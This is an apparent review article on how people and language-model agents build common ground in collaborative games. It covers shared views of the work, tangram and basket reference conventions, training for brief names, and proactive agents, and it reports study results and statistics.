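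Committing early causes a different loss, because the solver treats the rooms already agreed as the fixed beginning of the route and optimises only the rest. Once the pair has settled the first hallway, 24 of the 60 round trips remain possible. If the best one is among the other 36, the pair can no longer choose it, because the agent has no action that removes a room from the agreed list. The agent could reject a bad proposal before it reached the list, but rejections made up only 0.1% of its actions in self-play. This figure does not mean that it accepted everything, since it could also make a counterproposal, which counts as a suggestion.

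### The same agents with people

People then played 50 games with the baseline agent and 50 with the solver agent, which was the better planner. Pairs with the solver agent found the best route more often (20% of games, compared with 10% for the baseline) but completed fewer games (76%, compared with 88%).

Neither difference is well established. The best-route figures are five games against ten, and if the agents were equally good, a difference at least this large would arise about 26% of the time by Fisher's exact test. For the completed games, 44 against 38, the figure is about 19%. With 50 games, a measured rate of 20% is compatible with a true rate from about 11% to 33%. An 80% chance of detecting a real difference between rates of 10% and 20% would require around 200 games per agent. Jeknić and colleagues also mention a difference between weekday and weekend sampling, so the two groups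 of players may have differed somewhat.

The solver agent's drop from 45% in self-play to 20% with people may not be due to the human partner alone, because the games with people used different, possibly harder, coin maps. The researchers wanted to see whether the agent could cope with unfamiliar maps, which is a useful test, but the puzzle and the partner changed at the same time.

They did not test pairs of people either, so the performance gap in this game is unknown. It could be small, because people are poor at comparing dozens of routes in their heads, or large, because people can reopen an earlier decision when a new number makes it look bad.

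The agent's records will probably work less well with a person than with a copy of itself. A copy reports its coins as numbers, but a person may write only that the kitchen looks good. The partner graph then has no number to store, so the solver keeps counting the hallway to the kitchen as zero. A person may also want to swap two rooms that the pair agreed on earlier. That change would appear in the chat but not in the visited list, so the person and the agent would follow different routes while each believed the other shared the plan.

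### GPT-4.1 with and without a view of the work

Partners who can see the work don't have to remember its state or ask about it. Poelitz and colleagues tested how much seeing the work helps a person working with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. In their block puzzle, the director (the "Helper") sees a target pattern of four pieces. The matcher (the "Worker") has to find those four among 24 pieces, many of them similar, and arrange them. After a practice round, each person solved four puzzles, which used the same four pieces in different arrangements.

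Of the 40 participants, 20 were directors, with GPT-4.1 as the matcher, and 20 were matchers. For 10 people in each role, the director received a snapshot of the work area whenever the matcher sent a message to report a move. For the other 10, the director never saw the work area and had to rely on the chat.

Pairs reproduced the target exactly more often with the shared view than without it, and the difference was statistically significant (p < 0.001). However, this test combines results for human and GPT-4.1 directors. A human director can look at the snapshot and spot a misplaced piece, while GPT-4.1 has to recognise the mistake in an image. The effect could come from both groups or mainly from one.

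Accuracy did not improve over the four puzzles in either condition, although pairs could have narrowed the options by noticing which pieces kept returning. Ignoring rotations, this would have cut the number of ways the matcher could fill the four places from 24 × 23 × 22 × 21 = 255,024 to 24. Still, with 20 participants in each condition, a moderate improvement could have gone undetected. For example, a rise from 10 correct puzzles out of 20 to 15 might easily not have been statistically significant.

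### Human pairs on the original puzzle

Poelitz and colleagues adapted the puzzle from experiments on human pairs, which give some idea of what to expect from two people. In those experiments the partners talked instead of typing, and the matcher chose four pieces from a set of eight. The researchers asked them to work as fast as they could. Gergle, Kraut and Fussell (2004), in *Language Efficiency and Visual Technology*, compared a live view of the matcher's work with a view delayed by three seconds and with no view at all. The same researchers later ran a similar comparison, followed by one between a live view and snapshots that the matcher sent by pressing a button, as Gergle, Kraut and Fussell (2013) report in *Using Visual Information for Grounding and Awareness in Collaborative Tasks*. These are the mean times per puzzle, in seconds:

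| Experiment | Human pairs | Live view | Delayed view or snapshots | No view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 12 | 52.3 | 69.6 (delay) | 76.7 |
| 2013, first experiment | 12 | 51.3 | 69.0 (delay) | 74.6 |
| 2013, second experiment | 32 | 50.5 | 72.5 (snapshots) | not tested |

Pairs with a live view were about 30% faster than pairs with none, and a three-second delay removed most of the advantage. GPT-4.1 and its partners had only snapshots, a weak form of shared view by this standard. But timing probably matters less in a typed chat, where nobody can correct a partner mid-movement.

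A view helped most when the pieces were hard to describe. In one version of the 2004 experiment, the pieces slowly changed colour, with a major change about every five seconds, so descriptions soon went out of date. In the first 2013 experiment, some pairs had plain coloured pieces and others had tartan ones. Without a view, the pairs with tartan pieces took much longer, but with a live view the difference almost disappeared.

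The second 2013 experiment also separated two uses of the director's view. The director can see how far the work has got, which psychologists call situation awareness, and whether the matcher has understood the last description, which is part of grounding. In some puzzles the researchers rotated or flipped the director's picture of both the work area and the target. The director could still compare the two and see what was missing, but "to the left" no longer meant the same thing to both partners. The mean time rose from 37 to 86 seconds. Pairs used fewer spatial terms, but they did not talk more about how the task was progressing, as they would have if they had lost track of it. An up-to-date record of the task therefore doesn't guarantee that two partners can talk about it. Similarly, an AI director may receive a perfect snapshot and still describe the pieces in terms that mean little to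 the person.

The human pairs took longer without a view, but they made hardly any more mistakes. They solved the vast majority of puzzles correctly in the 2004 experiment and the first 2013 experiment, and in the latter Gergle and colleagues found negligible differences in errors between conditions. One of their transcripts shows how the partners managed. With a view, a matcher silently moved the right piece and the director went straight on to its position. In another pair, without a view, the matcher said "I got it", but the director went on describing the piece. The director explained where it belonged only after the matcher had said it again, and the matcher then confirmed that the piece was in place.

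Poelitz and colleagues list the higher accuracy with a shared view among the results that confirm predictions from research on human pairs. It fits the general finding that a shared view helps. But in the human experiments they followed most closely, pairs without a shared view took longer, whereas pairs with GPT-4.1 were less accurate without one. This comparison is uncertain because the tasks differ. With 24 similar pieces and a typed chat, human pairs might also have made more mistakes without a shared view, but Poelitz and colleagues did not test human pairs.

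### Words, references and repairs

The chat logs suggest why the pairs with GPT-4.1 did not make up for the missing view. Human pairs in earlier experiments talked more when they couldn't see the work, but these pairs used about the same number of words in both conditions. Comparing each of the 20 conversations with a view to each of the 20 without gives 400 comparisons, so the U statistic would be around 200 if neither condition tended to produce more words. The reported value was 186.

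People who directed with a view used fewer words as the four puzzles went on, much as the tangram directors did. Those who directed without a view did not, because they tended to give grid positions and exact descriptions from the start and so had less to cut. GPT-4.1 as director showed the reverse pattern, using fewer words over time only when it had no view. Poelitz and colleagues attribute this reduction to a lack of grounding, not to growing efficiency. The trend is doubtful, however. They report it as significant with F = 3.91, but a standard F test with their 28 degrees of freedom requires about 4.20 at the 5% level.

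GPT-4.1 kept repeating full descriptions of the pieces, such as "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern", when "the checkerboard" would have been enough. Most of the noun phrases in the chats came only from the model. People used fewer and shorter phrases, most of which the model also used, and the set of phrases both partners used shrank as they worked through the puzzles.

Some people did adopt one kind of reference from the model, the pieces' identification numbers. As matcher, GPT-4.1 had to include these numbers in its commands to move pieces, and it mentioned them in its messages. Some people then wrote instructions like "put ID0 on 0,0", which saved typing and left no doubt about which piece they meant. But the person did most of the adapting, having to remember the numbers from one puzzle to the next or ask the model for a list, while the model kept sending its long descriptions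 alongside the numbers.

To study grounding, the researchers had another model, GPT-5.2, label each message as a presentation, a request for clarification, a repair or an acceptance. They expected more requests for clarification and repairs without a shared view, because the partners had only words to rely on. But in the games where a person directed, both the person and GPT-4.1 made significantly fewer without a shared view than with one. Most messages were acceptances. With a shared view, the model asked for clarification less often as the puzzles went on, as expected if it was learning, but the human directors kept having to make repairs.

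In one example from a study by Poelitz and colleagues, a director asked GPT-4.1 to place a cream piece with horizontal lines and then told it to turn the piece by 90 degrees. When the director asked for the same piece in the next puzzle, GPT-4.1 placed it unturned, and the director had to repeat the correction. Poelitz and colleagues describe this as forgetting. The model may have lost the correction, but it may also have had it available and treated it as applying only to the earlier pattern. A partner with common ground would at least have had a reason to ask whether to turn the piece again. A stored list of past corrections would keep them available, but the model would still have to judge whether each one applies to a new pattern.

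In another example, GPT-4.1 was the director and couldn't see the person's board. It described a piece and its position, and the person asked, "is that right?" The model answered that it couldn't see the person's progress and went on to the next piece. A human director who couldn't see the board could have asked what the person had placed and where, and compared the answer with the target. The model missed this chance to find a mistake, and the person learned that asking was of little use. Poelitz and colleagues suspect that this is why people's own questions declined as well.

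In a classic experiment with human pairs, accuracy fell in a similar way when the listener couldn't respond. Clark and Krych (2004), in *Speaking while monitoring addressees for understanding*, had directors tell builders how to assemble models. Pairs were much slower when the director couldn't see the builder's workspace, but they made many more errors when the builder had only an audiotape of the instructions. People who built without a shared view in the GPT-4.1 study could question their partner, but in exchanges like the one above, their situation was closer to that of the builders with the tape.

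## Agreeing on what to call things

In the block puzzle, GPT-4.1 kept sending full descriptions of pieces that its partner could have recognised from a word or two. When two people refer to the same thing repeatedly, they usually shorten their description until it works as a name. This shared way of referring to something is called a convention. Psychologists also call it a conceptual pact when a pair makes it within a single conversation.

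### How a description becomes a name

Hawkins, Frank and Goodman (2019), in *Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games*, followed this process in 83 pairs of people who typed to each other online. The director saw one of 12 tangrams highlighted and described it, and the matcher clicked on a figure. The director then learned which figure the matcher had chosen, and the matcher learned which one was the target. Each figure was the target once per round for six rounds.

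The first description tends to be long because the director doesn't yet know which details the matcher will recognise. In a 1960s experiment, one description began as "the one that looks like an upside-down martini glass in a wire stand". In the first round of the online game, 75% of matchers sent at least one message, and about half of all matcher messages contained a question mark. The matcher's choice also gives the director evidence, and directors shortened their descriptions more after a correct choice than after an error.

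Directors tended to drop whole phrases and clauses together, leaving mainly nouns and adjectives. They were more likely to keep words they had first used mostly for one figure than words that fitted several. The martini glass in its wire stand ended up as "martini". By the last round, only 4% of matchers wrote anything.

Different pairs settled on different names for the same figure, but each pair kept to its own. Hawkins and colleagues also cite experiments in which the short names did not carry over when a new matcher joined the director. Unlike a good description, which works with any matcher, a convention depends on what two particular people have already said to each other.

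### Accuracy, length and overlap

Researchers look for conventions with three measures. Accuracy is the share of targets that the matcher identifies. Length is usually the number of words. Lexical overlap compares the words in a description with those the pair used for the same target in the previous round. The two main experiments with LLM partners calculate overlap differently:

Jaccard overlap = words in both descriptions / words in either description

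proportion reused = content words in both descriptions / content words in the new description

If a pair shortens "ice skater, two arms" to "ice skater", the Jaccard overlap is 2/4 = 0.5, while the proportion reused is 2/2 = 1. The Jaccard measure therefore lowers the score for shortening, which is characteristic of human conventions. It also gives higher scores to long messages. Replacing one word in a six-word description leaves five shared words out of seven, an overlap of 0.71, while the same change in a 56-word description with no repeated words leaves 55 out of 57, or 0.96.

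Two partners who use the same long description every time can thus score well on accuracy and overlap without becoming more efficient. Messages can also get shorter because a speaker is giving up, so researchers have to interpret the three measures together.

### Ten tangrams with GPT-5

Jones and colleagues had pairs play 50 rounds with the same ten tangrams, in five blocks that each included every figure once. In each round, the director described the target, and the matcher chose a figure without replying. Both then saw whether the choice was right, and they swapped roles for the next round. The AI partner was GPT-5, run at low reasoning effort in October 2025.

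| Kind of pair | Accuracy, first block | Accuracy, last block | Words per description, first block | Words per description, last block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-human | 81% | 93% | 20 | 6 |
| Human-AI | 54% | about 70% | between the other two | about 30 |
| AI-AI | 56% | 99% | 58 | 56 |

Human pairs outperformed mixed pairs by 27 percentage points in the first block and about 23 in the last, so most of the gap was present before the partners had much shared history. The mixed pairs also learned less from that history. Human pairs cut their error rate by almost two-thirds, from 19% to 7%, while mixed pairs cut theirs by about one-third, from 46% to 30%. Two copies of GPT-5 started almost as badly as the mixed pairs, but they reached 86% accuracy in the second block and made almost no errors by the fourth.

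Jaccard overlap rose from about 0.23 to 0.43 in human pairs and to only 0.30 in mixed pairs. In AI-AI pairs, it ended at about twice the human level. Some of that lead comes from how overlap is measured, because the two copies of the model sent long messages that barely changed in length.

People and GPT-5 also described the figures differently. The researchers had GPT-5 mini classify the descriptions. It labeled 68% of those from human pairs as analogies, such as a skater or a dancer, and 12% as geometric. In AI-AI pairs, it labeled only 5% as analogies, 38% as geometric and 57% as a mix of the two. People also wrote longer messages to GPT-5 than to other people, so even the human's descriptions in mixed pairs were less likely to become short names.

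In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues told GPT-5 to use analogies, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them further as the game went on. One instruction read "SERIOUSLY—in later rounds just 1-2 words". They had watched two copies play and adjusted the prompt until the copies' messages resembled people's. With this prompt, the copies used short messages and still achieved very high accuracy and overlap.

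The researchers then compared 39 mixed pairs using this humanlike prompt, 39 using the original prompt and 32 human pairs. With the new prompt, messages in the GPT-5 pairs became as short as those in human pairs. Accuracy was slightly higher than with the original prompt (p = 0.04), but overlap did not improve significantly, and both remained well below the level of human pairs. People rated GPT-5 higher with the new prompt than with the original on helpfulness, adaptation and the other exit questions, but lower than human partners. Of those who played with the new version, 59% thought it was human, compared with 12% of those who played with the original and 84% of those who played with a person.

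### Twelve baskets with GPT-5.2

Zeng and colleagues used photographs of baskets, which have no obvious individual names and are harder to compare to dancers or skaters. The director described 12 baskets in order, and the matcher had to find them among 18 and arrange them in the same order. Each pair played four rounds, with the order changed each time. Unlike the tangram players, they kept the same roles throughout and could chat freely. The model was GPT-5.2, with reasoning switched off so it would reply quickly.

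A person or the model could take either role, which made four kinds of pair. The table shows the average change from one round to the next. Changes marked "n.s." were not statistically significant.

| Director and matcher | Pairs | Accuracy in round 1 | Change in accuracy per round | Change in words per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human and human | 32 | 80% | +4.0 points | −75 |
| Human and AI | 22 | lowest of the four | −1.1 points (n.s.) | −129 (n.s.) |
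| AI and human | 17 | 85% | −15.3 points | −25 (n.s.) |
| AI and AI | 18 | 92% | −5.3 points | +11 (n.s.) |

Only human pairs improved. One pair finished all four rounds in 28 minutes with two mistakes, both in the first round, and came to call one basket the "scary rodent". Another pair called a difficult basket "the one we worked hard on last time", which no one else would understand.

Pairs in which a person directed GPT-5.2 used more words and more turns than any other kind of pair. In one game, the person described a basket as the front-facing rabbit, and the model asked whether it had little feet. The person included the feet in later descriptions. By the fourth round, "the front facing rabbit with feet" was enough, but the model still mentioned the red eyes again when confirming.

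When GPT-5.2 directed a person, accuracy fell by 15.3 points per round, or about 46 points between the first round and the fourth. The proportion of words reused also fell, as the model added new details to descriptions that had already worked. Some human matchers asked questions at first and later gave up.

After the game, the players rated their partners from 1 to 5. For human partners, the ratings below are averages of those given by directors and matchers.

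| Quality rated | Human partner | AI matcher | AI director |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 4.8 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Helpfulness | 4.6 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Understanding | 4.6 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Adaptability | 4.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Improvement in the collaboration | 4.7 | 2.8 | 2.1 |

Players gave their lowest rating to improvement with an AI director, which is consistent with the collapse in accuracy. They had usually recognised the model as an AI. On a scale from 0 (definitely AI) to 100 (definitely human), they rated it about 13 and human partners 77. Their opinions of AI may have affected the ratings, but could not have caused the model's errors.

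### Baskets described in the wrong order

Part of the drop in accuracy came from GPT-5.2 sometimes describing the baskets in the wrong order after the first round, rather than from problems with names. In one game, the human matcher had asked many questions to work out which of two similar baskets the model meant, and had placed it correctly twice. In the third round, the model described a basket shaped like a cat's head when it should have described that one. In the fourth, it described yet another basket, and when the matcher objected that it "was already placed", the model replied as if that settled the matter.

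The pair loses the point if the director describes the wrong basket, even when the matcher finds exactly the basket described. If the director skips the fourth basket and the matcher keeps filling the next free position, baskets 5 to 12 all end up one place too early, and nine of the 12 positions can be wrong although every description worked. This failure to track the task can also reduce the measured overlap, because a description of the wrong basket shares few words with the earlier description of the right one.

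Zeng and colleagues have published their transcripts, so researchers could rescore each placement against the basket the director actually described. This would show how much of the fall in accuracy came from names and how much from the order.

Some small follow-ups point towards the order. The researchers ran AI-AI pairs with a simpler prompt, with more reasoning and with two different models, playing each version at most twice. These are the percentages of correct placements:

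| AI-AI pair | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning (main experiment) | 92 | 90 | 84 | 77 |
| Simpler prompt | 100 | 83 | 83 | 75 |
| Low reasoning | 100 | 92 | 100 | 92 |
| Medium reasoning | 92 | 92 | 100 | 92 |
| High reasoning | 92 | 92 | 83 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro | 92 | 71 | 75 | 50 |
| The same models with roles swapped | 83 | 83 | 75 | 50 |
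| GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 25 | 42 | 50 | 8 |
| The same models with roles swapped | 33 | 50 | 50 | 63 |

The three reasoning versions started at 92% or 100% accuracy, so they had little room to improve. Zeng and colleagues see no evidence of common ground in them because their accuracy did not rise steadily. The lack of a steady decline, which the pairs without reasoning did show, is more informative. All three reasoning versions finished at 92% or above, compared with 77% without reasoning. This difference is only suggestive, because one basket changes the accuracy of a single game by 8.3 points, but we would expect it if reasoning helped the director keep track of its place.

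Pairs of different models did worse than pairs of copies of the same model, which suggests that copies benefit from describing and interpreting things alike. But the scores of pairs that included Claude Opus 4.5 are hard to explain this way. One of them fell to 8% in the last round, close to the roughly 6% expected from placing 12 of the 18 baskets at random. A pair that understood even a few descriptions should do better, so something besides naming probably went wrong.

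### Whether two copies form conventions

The tangram and basket experiments seem to contradict each other, since copies of GPT-5 rose to 99% and copies of GPT-5.2 fell to 77%. A team with members from both earlier studies investigated the difference in *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Paige and colleagues, 2026). They ran 40 AI-AI games with baskets, half with GPT-5.2 and half with the newer GPT-5.5. For each model, half of the games used the implicit style of the original basket prompt, which asked the director to be concise but informative, and the other half used the explicit style of the humanlike tangram prompt.

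| | Jones and colleagues | Zeng and colleagues | Zeng, Paige and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5, low reasoning | GPT-5.2, no reasoning | GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 |
| Target | One highlighted tangram | Next of 12 baskets | Next of 12 baskets |
| Roles | Alternating | Fixed | Fixed |
| Feedback | After each choice | After each round | After each round |
| Pictures from earlier rounds | Kept in the prompt | Not shown again | Kept in the prompt |
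| AI-AI accuracy | Rose from 56% to 99% | Fell from 92% to 77% | High with both prompts |

With the implicit prompt, GPT-5.2 pairs used about 1,251 words per round and GPT-5.5 pairs about 710, and these counts fell only slightly over time. The explicit prompt cut them by 63% for GPT-5.2 and 76% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 then used names such as "rect picnic" and "bunny red eye". Its descriptions of all 12 baskets totaled 59 words in the first round and 33 in the fifth, or fewer than three per basket, and its accuracy was 97.5%. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell to 92.5% in its last round with this prompt. Some short names, such as "dark round basket", were stable but fitted several baskets.

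Zeng, Paige and colleagues conclude that the earlier studies got different results because of their prompts. This convincingly explains the difference in message length but not in accuracy, because Jones's pairs reached 99% with their original prompt, which did not tell them to shorten anything. In the new games, accuracy was high with both prompts, even though the roles stayed fixed and feedback came only after each round. So role switching and immediate feedback may help, but two copies can do well without them.

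The pictures are a more likely cause. In the first basket experiment, GPT-5.2 still had the old conversations, which were full of basket numbers that no longer applied, but not the pictures they referred to. The new version kept the earlier pictures with correct and incorrect placements marked, labelled each round clearly and warned the model not to reuse old position numbers. It also corrected the original software, so we can't attribute the improvement to the pictures alone. The tangram director could not lose its place this way because the target was always highlighted.

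Results for AI-AI pairs also vary greatly with the model. In *Comparing Human & Machine Communication Patterns through a Tangram Game*, Zhao and Conwell (2025) found that AI pairs were 10–30% accurate over six rounds, while people improved from 78% to 96%. *TRACE* (2026) lists the five models as GPT-4o, GPT-5 mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models' first descriptions as directors seemed largely accurate, which suggests that they had more trouble as matchers.

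Two copies of a model may be highly accurate without having formed a convention, because a long description may work equally well for a copy with no shared history. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, tested for conventions using 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents at high reasoning effort and recordings of 42 human pairs. They built artificial pairs by combining a round from one pair with a similar round from another pair describing the same target. If partners share words because of their history together, shared words should be rarer in the artificial pairs.

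In human pairs, about one turn in five contained wording that the partners shared, and the odds of this were almost seven times higher in real pairs than in artificial ones. For GPT-5, about 98% of turns contained shared wording in both real and artificial pairs. The agents also kept about 90% of their initial number of content words throughout, while people dropped to about 30%.

The comparison is less conclusive than it looks, because GPT-5's turns averaged about 59 words, against seven for people, and almost any two turns that long would share a phrase. The measure was already at 98%, so it couldn't rise much for real pairs. The agents also had few opportunities to develop names, since their games ended whenever one of them revealed the target's label, and they mentioned each figure only 1.7 times on average, compared with 3.9 for people.

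The rise in accuracy from 56% to 99% in the tangram game shows that copies of GPT-5 learned from earlier rounds. The director may have repeated a long description almost word for word, so the matcher could look up which figure was correct last time. The pair would then benefit from their shared history without needing to agree on a perspective. A good test would be to replace one copy halfway through the game with another that had played with a different partner. If accuracy did not drop, the descriptions were not specific to the pair.

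### Why names fail between people and models

One explanation is that speaking takes a model no effort, so there is no pressure to be brief. This fits the finding that GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 all remained wordy without explicit instructions. But length does not seem to be the main cause of the performance gap, because the humanlike prompt matched human length and accuracy was still far below that of human pairs. The shorter descriptions may even have done some harm, since a director who starts with two words may leave out details that the matcher needs in order to accept the name.

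Jones and colleagues instead favour the explanation that people and models interpret the figures differently, which would account for a large gap in the first block. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference in groups that mixed people with agents based on Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a model that can process images. Members described the same tangram for 40 rounds with changing partners and saw how similar each pair's descriptions were. When one-eighth of the members were agents, about 80% of the final descriptions used real-world analogies, with words like "rabbit" and "sit". This fell to 5% in groups where three-quarters were agents, and words like "triangle" and "square" dominated.

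Before any interaction, the agents' descriptions were much more alike than people's were. In the first half of the game, people adopted more of their partners' wording than agents did. Agreement was weakest in groups where agents made up a third or a half, and stronger where either people or agents were a large majority. But these groups only had to produce similar text about one figure, and their descriptions never had to help anyone pick it out of a set. The experiment therefore supports a difference in how people and agents habitually describe things more directly than a difference in what they understand.

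The humanlike prompt also partly tested this explanation. It raised the share of analogies in mixed pairs from 24% to 53%, closer to the human share of 68%, but accuracy stayed well below the human level. A lack of analogies alone therefore doesn't explain the gap, though mismatched analogies still could. For example, a person may see a kneeling monk in the figure that GPT-5 calls a leaping dancer.

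The first block poses another problem for this account. Two copies of GPT-5 should interpret the figures alike, yet they began at 56%, close to the mixed pairs. The model may have trouble recognising a figure from a description, whoever wrote it. In *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision–language models*, Tan, Prystawski and colleagues (2025) gave models the matcher's task in games of this kind. The models did better than chance but much worse than people when they had no relevant earlier rounds to draw on, and improved dramatically when they did.

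The accuracy results support this view. In the first round, before the wrong order had caused many errors, people directed by GPT-5.2 placed 85% of the baskets correctly, slightly more than people directed by other people. Accuracy was lowest when GPT-5.2 had to interpret a person's descriptions. GPT-5.2's long descriptions were tiresome, but both people and copies of GPT-5.2 could use them. The shorter human descriptions worked best with other people.

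This may also be why the humanlike prompt helped so little. The partners alternated roles, so GPT-5 was the matcher in half of the rounds, where telling it to write shorter descriptions could help only indirectly. The published accuracy figures combine both roles. Separating them by role would show whether the remaining gap comes mainly from people misunderstanding GPT-5 or from GPT-5 misunderstanding people.

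A third explanation is that models don't build on what has worked. Human directors, and GPT-5 when directing a copy of itself, reused more words from a description that had succeeded than from one that had failed. GPT-5 showed no significant difference when directing a person, which would make its names hard for the person to learn. But with the humanlike prompt, GPT-5 did reuse successful descriptions more, and this didn't close the gap. Such reuse may still be necessary to form a convention.

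The prompt changed length, analogies and reuse at once, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Together, at least in the form GPT-5 produced them, the three changes didn't make up the difference. The follow-up with GPT-5.5 included no human players, so we don't know whether a newer model would do better with a person.

### Training a model to use short names

Instructions can make recent models brief, but training could teach them when a shorter description will work. In *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025) used software to find places in 2,000 television scripts where a character mentioned something and later referred to it with a shorter phrase. From these they built about 21,000 pairs of continuations, one preferred and one not, and trained the model to favour the preferred one.

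About half of the examples taught the model to use the shorter phrase for a later mention. The others taught it to keep the full phrase for the first mention, when the listener had no earlier description to rely on. The model also learned to produce a marker before a later mention, which helped it distinguish the two cases.

The researchers tested the trained models in a word game. A speaker described one of four everyday objects without using its name, and the listener, GPT-4o mini, had to choose it. Each object came up six times. After training, Google's Gemma 2 9B shortened its messages by 26% over the game, from 42 characters to 31, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B shortened its messages by 14%, from 48 to 42. Both became more accurate as their messages shrank. Untrained models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not become more efficient and often wrote longer messages over time. On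 a test of general ability, Gemma gained 0.2 points from the training and Llama lost 0.8.

People ended at 17 characters, so a large difference remained. But that figure covers only people who formed conventions. It excludes the 35.5% of human speakers who kept changing their descriptions, in some cases apparently because they thought the task required it.

Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, trained a speaker model using simulated games with a listener model, without examples of human conventions. For each target, the speaker produced four descriptions and the listener guessed the target from each. Training then favoured the shortest description that led to a correct guess over every longer one and every one that failed.

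Suppose the four descriptions have 12, 8, 5 and 3 words, and the listener fails only with the shortest. The five-word description then ranks above each of the other three in training. Five words might not have been enough in the first round, but in later rounds the listener can use the earlier descriptions and their targets, so shorter descriptions succeed more often. The speaker can therefore learn to use the shared history even though the training never directly rewards it for repeating a word.

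The trained Gemma 3 12B then described pictures to people, who had to pick each one out of four. With photographs, its messages became 41% shorter over the game while people's success rose by about 15%. With tangrams, the messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. The shorter messages also saved the listener effort, since by the fourth repetition people responded 52% faster to its descriptions of photographs, and 35% faster to those of tangrams, than to the descriptions of a model that did not adapt.

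Both parts of the reward were necessary. A model trained only for success was more accurate but did not improve over the game, and its messages grew 7% longer. With photographs and GPT-5 mini as the listener, training only for brevity reduced accuracy almost to chance. This helps explain the trouble with telling a model to use one or two words, since that instruction encourages brevity whether or not the partner has understood.

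These results also show that practice with another model can teach a model to be clearer to people, despite the failures of mixed pairs in the tangram game. But this task was easier because it had only four pictures, and the model always described while the person always chose. The model never had to understand a name that a person had invented, answer a question or accept a correction. Hua and colleagues note that their training also did not cover returning to a longer description when the listener is confused. Placing a trained model in Jones's game, where the partners take turns describing ten tangrams, would show whether learning to speak briefly also helps a model understand a person's descriptions.

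## Following, proposing and objecting

A language model produces nothing until a program prompts it, so an agent can take the initiative only when its software runs the model. The placement agent's software did this only when the person sent a message, so the agent stopped working whenever the person stopped typing, even with three objects still out of place.

### Triggers and moves

*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three triggers for an agent: a request from the user, an outside event such as a notification, and a review the agent starts itself. The paper also distinguishes how far the agent goes once triggered. It can prepare material without showing it, suggest something for approval, or act without asking.

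Vitry, Maeder and colleagues (2026), in *When May I Help You?*, built a reactive and a proactive version of one robot, both using GPT-4o. The robot helped pairs of people work through a series of timed puzzles in an escape room. The reactive version spoke only to answer someone who had said its name or to pass on scheduled hints. The proactive version responded to everything its microphones picked up. After 90 seconds without interaction, it asked the players how they were getting on and whether it could help.

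An agent that waits for messages can still take some initiative in its replies by proposing something, asking a question or objecting to a poor plan. To object, it must compare its partner's plan with the goal and be able to respond without carrying out the plan. The route-planning agents could do both, but they rarely rejected anything.

Suppose Ana and an agent are loading a van. Ana has the list of furniture, but only the agent can see inside the van. She writes, "Put the sofa in first," and the agent replies, "Done." She asks for the fridge next and gets the same reply. When she asks for the bookcase, the agent answers, "It doesn't fit." Ana asks how much space is left, works out that the sofa could stand on end, and tells the agent to unload everything and start again. The agent followed her instructions and told the truth, but Ana chose the order, had to think to ask about the space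 in a van she couldn't see, and found the solution herself.

A proactive agent could have asked at the start what else had to go in the van, and then suggested standing the sofa on end so that the bookcase would fit. Ana would only have had to list the furniture and say yes. Both agents can see the same van, but the proactive one uses what it sees to make a suggestion before Ana knows to ask for one.

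### A game with divided tools

In *Evaluating Generative Models as Interactive Emergent Representations of Human-Like Collaborative Behavior*, Shaji, Hassan and colleagues (2026) built a game that neither player can finish alone. The game's two-dimensional world has four pairs of boxes. One box in each pair shows a target colour, and the players change the other to match by using a coloured object on it. They can pick flowers by hand, but need an axe or a pickaxe to get other materials, such as wood, moss and pieces of rock. One player starts with the axe and the other with the pickaxe, and they can't simply hand the tools over.

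The agents can speak, move, handle objects and write private notes. After each action, the agent receives an update on nearby events and what the other player has said, so it can keep working without waiting for a message. The prompt doesn't explain how the tools work.

The researchers first ran 176 games between two copies of the same model, with a limit of 30 minutes. They used three models from 2025:

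| Model | Games completed | Mean time | Behaviour towards the partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 94 of 96 | 504 seconds | Balanced |
| MiniMax-M2 | 52 of 54 | 510 seconds | Least planning around the partner and fewest clarifications |
| Qwen3-Coder | 13 of 26 | 1,395 seconds | Most planning around the partner and most clarifications |

Other language models produced the last column by searching the game records for five behaviours. Introspection, such as an agent's private note that something had worked, was the most common across all games. Taking the partner's perspective and planning around the partner's actions came up about equally often. Clarification was less frequent and peaked at the start of games. Attributing unstated beliefs or feelings to the partner was the least common.

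MiniMax-M2 agents tended to work alone and sometimes repeated their partner's work, yet they finished almost as often and as quickly as GLM-4.6. Qwen3-Coder agents tried to divide the work but forgot which tools and actions they had. These results show that frequent questions and plans don't make up for losing track of the task, but three models are too few to show that coordination is useless.

The labels themselves are uncertain. To check them, one of the researchers labelled some of the records by hand, and the team calculated Cohen's kappa, which corrects the agreement between two raters for chance:

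κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The correction matters for rare behaviours. If 5% of the lines in a record contain a clarification, a program that never reports one agrees with the human on 95% of lines but has a kappa of 0. Shaji and colleagues describe the agreement as fair to substantial, which usually means kappa values from about 0.2 to 0.8. They had only one human annotator, and for each behaviour they chose the program that agreed best with that person's annotations. They don't mention testing the chosen programs on new records, where agreement may be lower.

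The definition of clarification is also broad. The examples given to the judging models include an offer of help and a private note, invisible to the partner, in which an agent is unsure what to do next. The prompts also told the agents to announce their plans and pay attention to their collaborator, so the behaviours were not entirely spontaneous.

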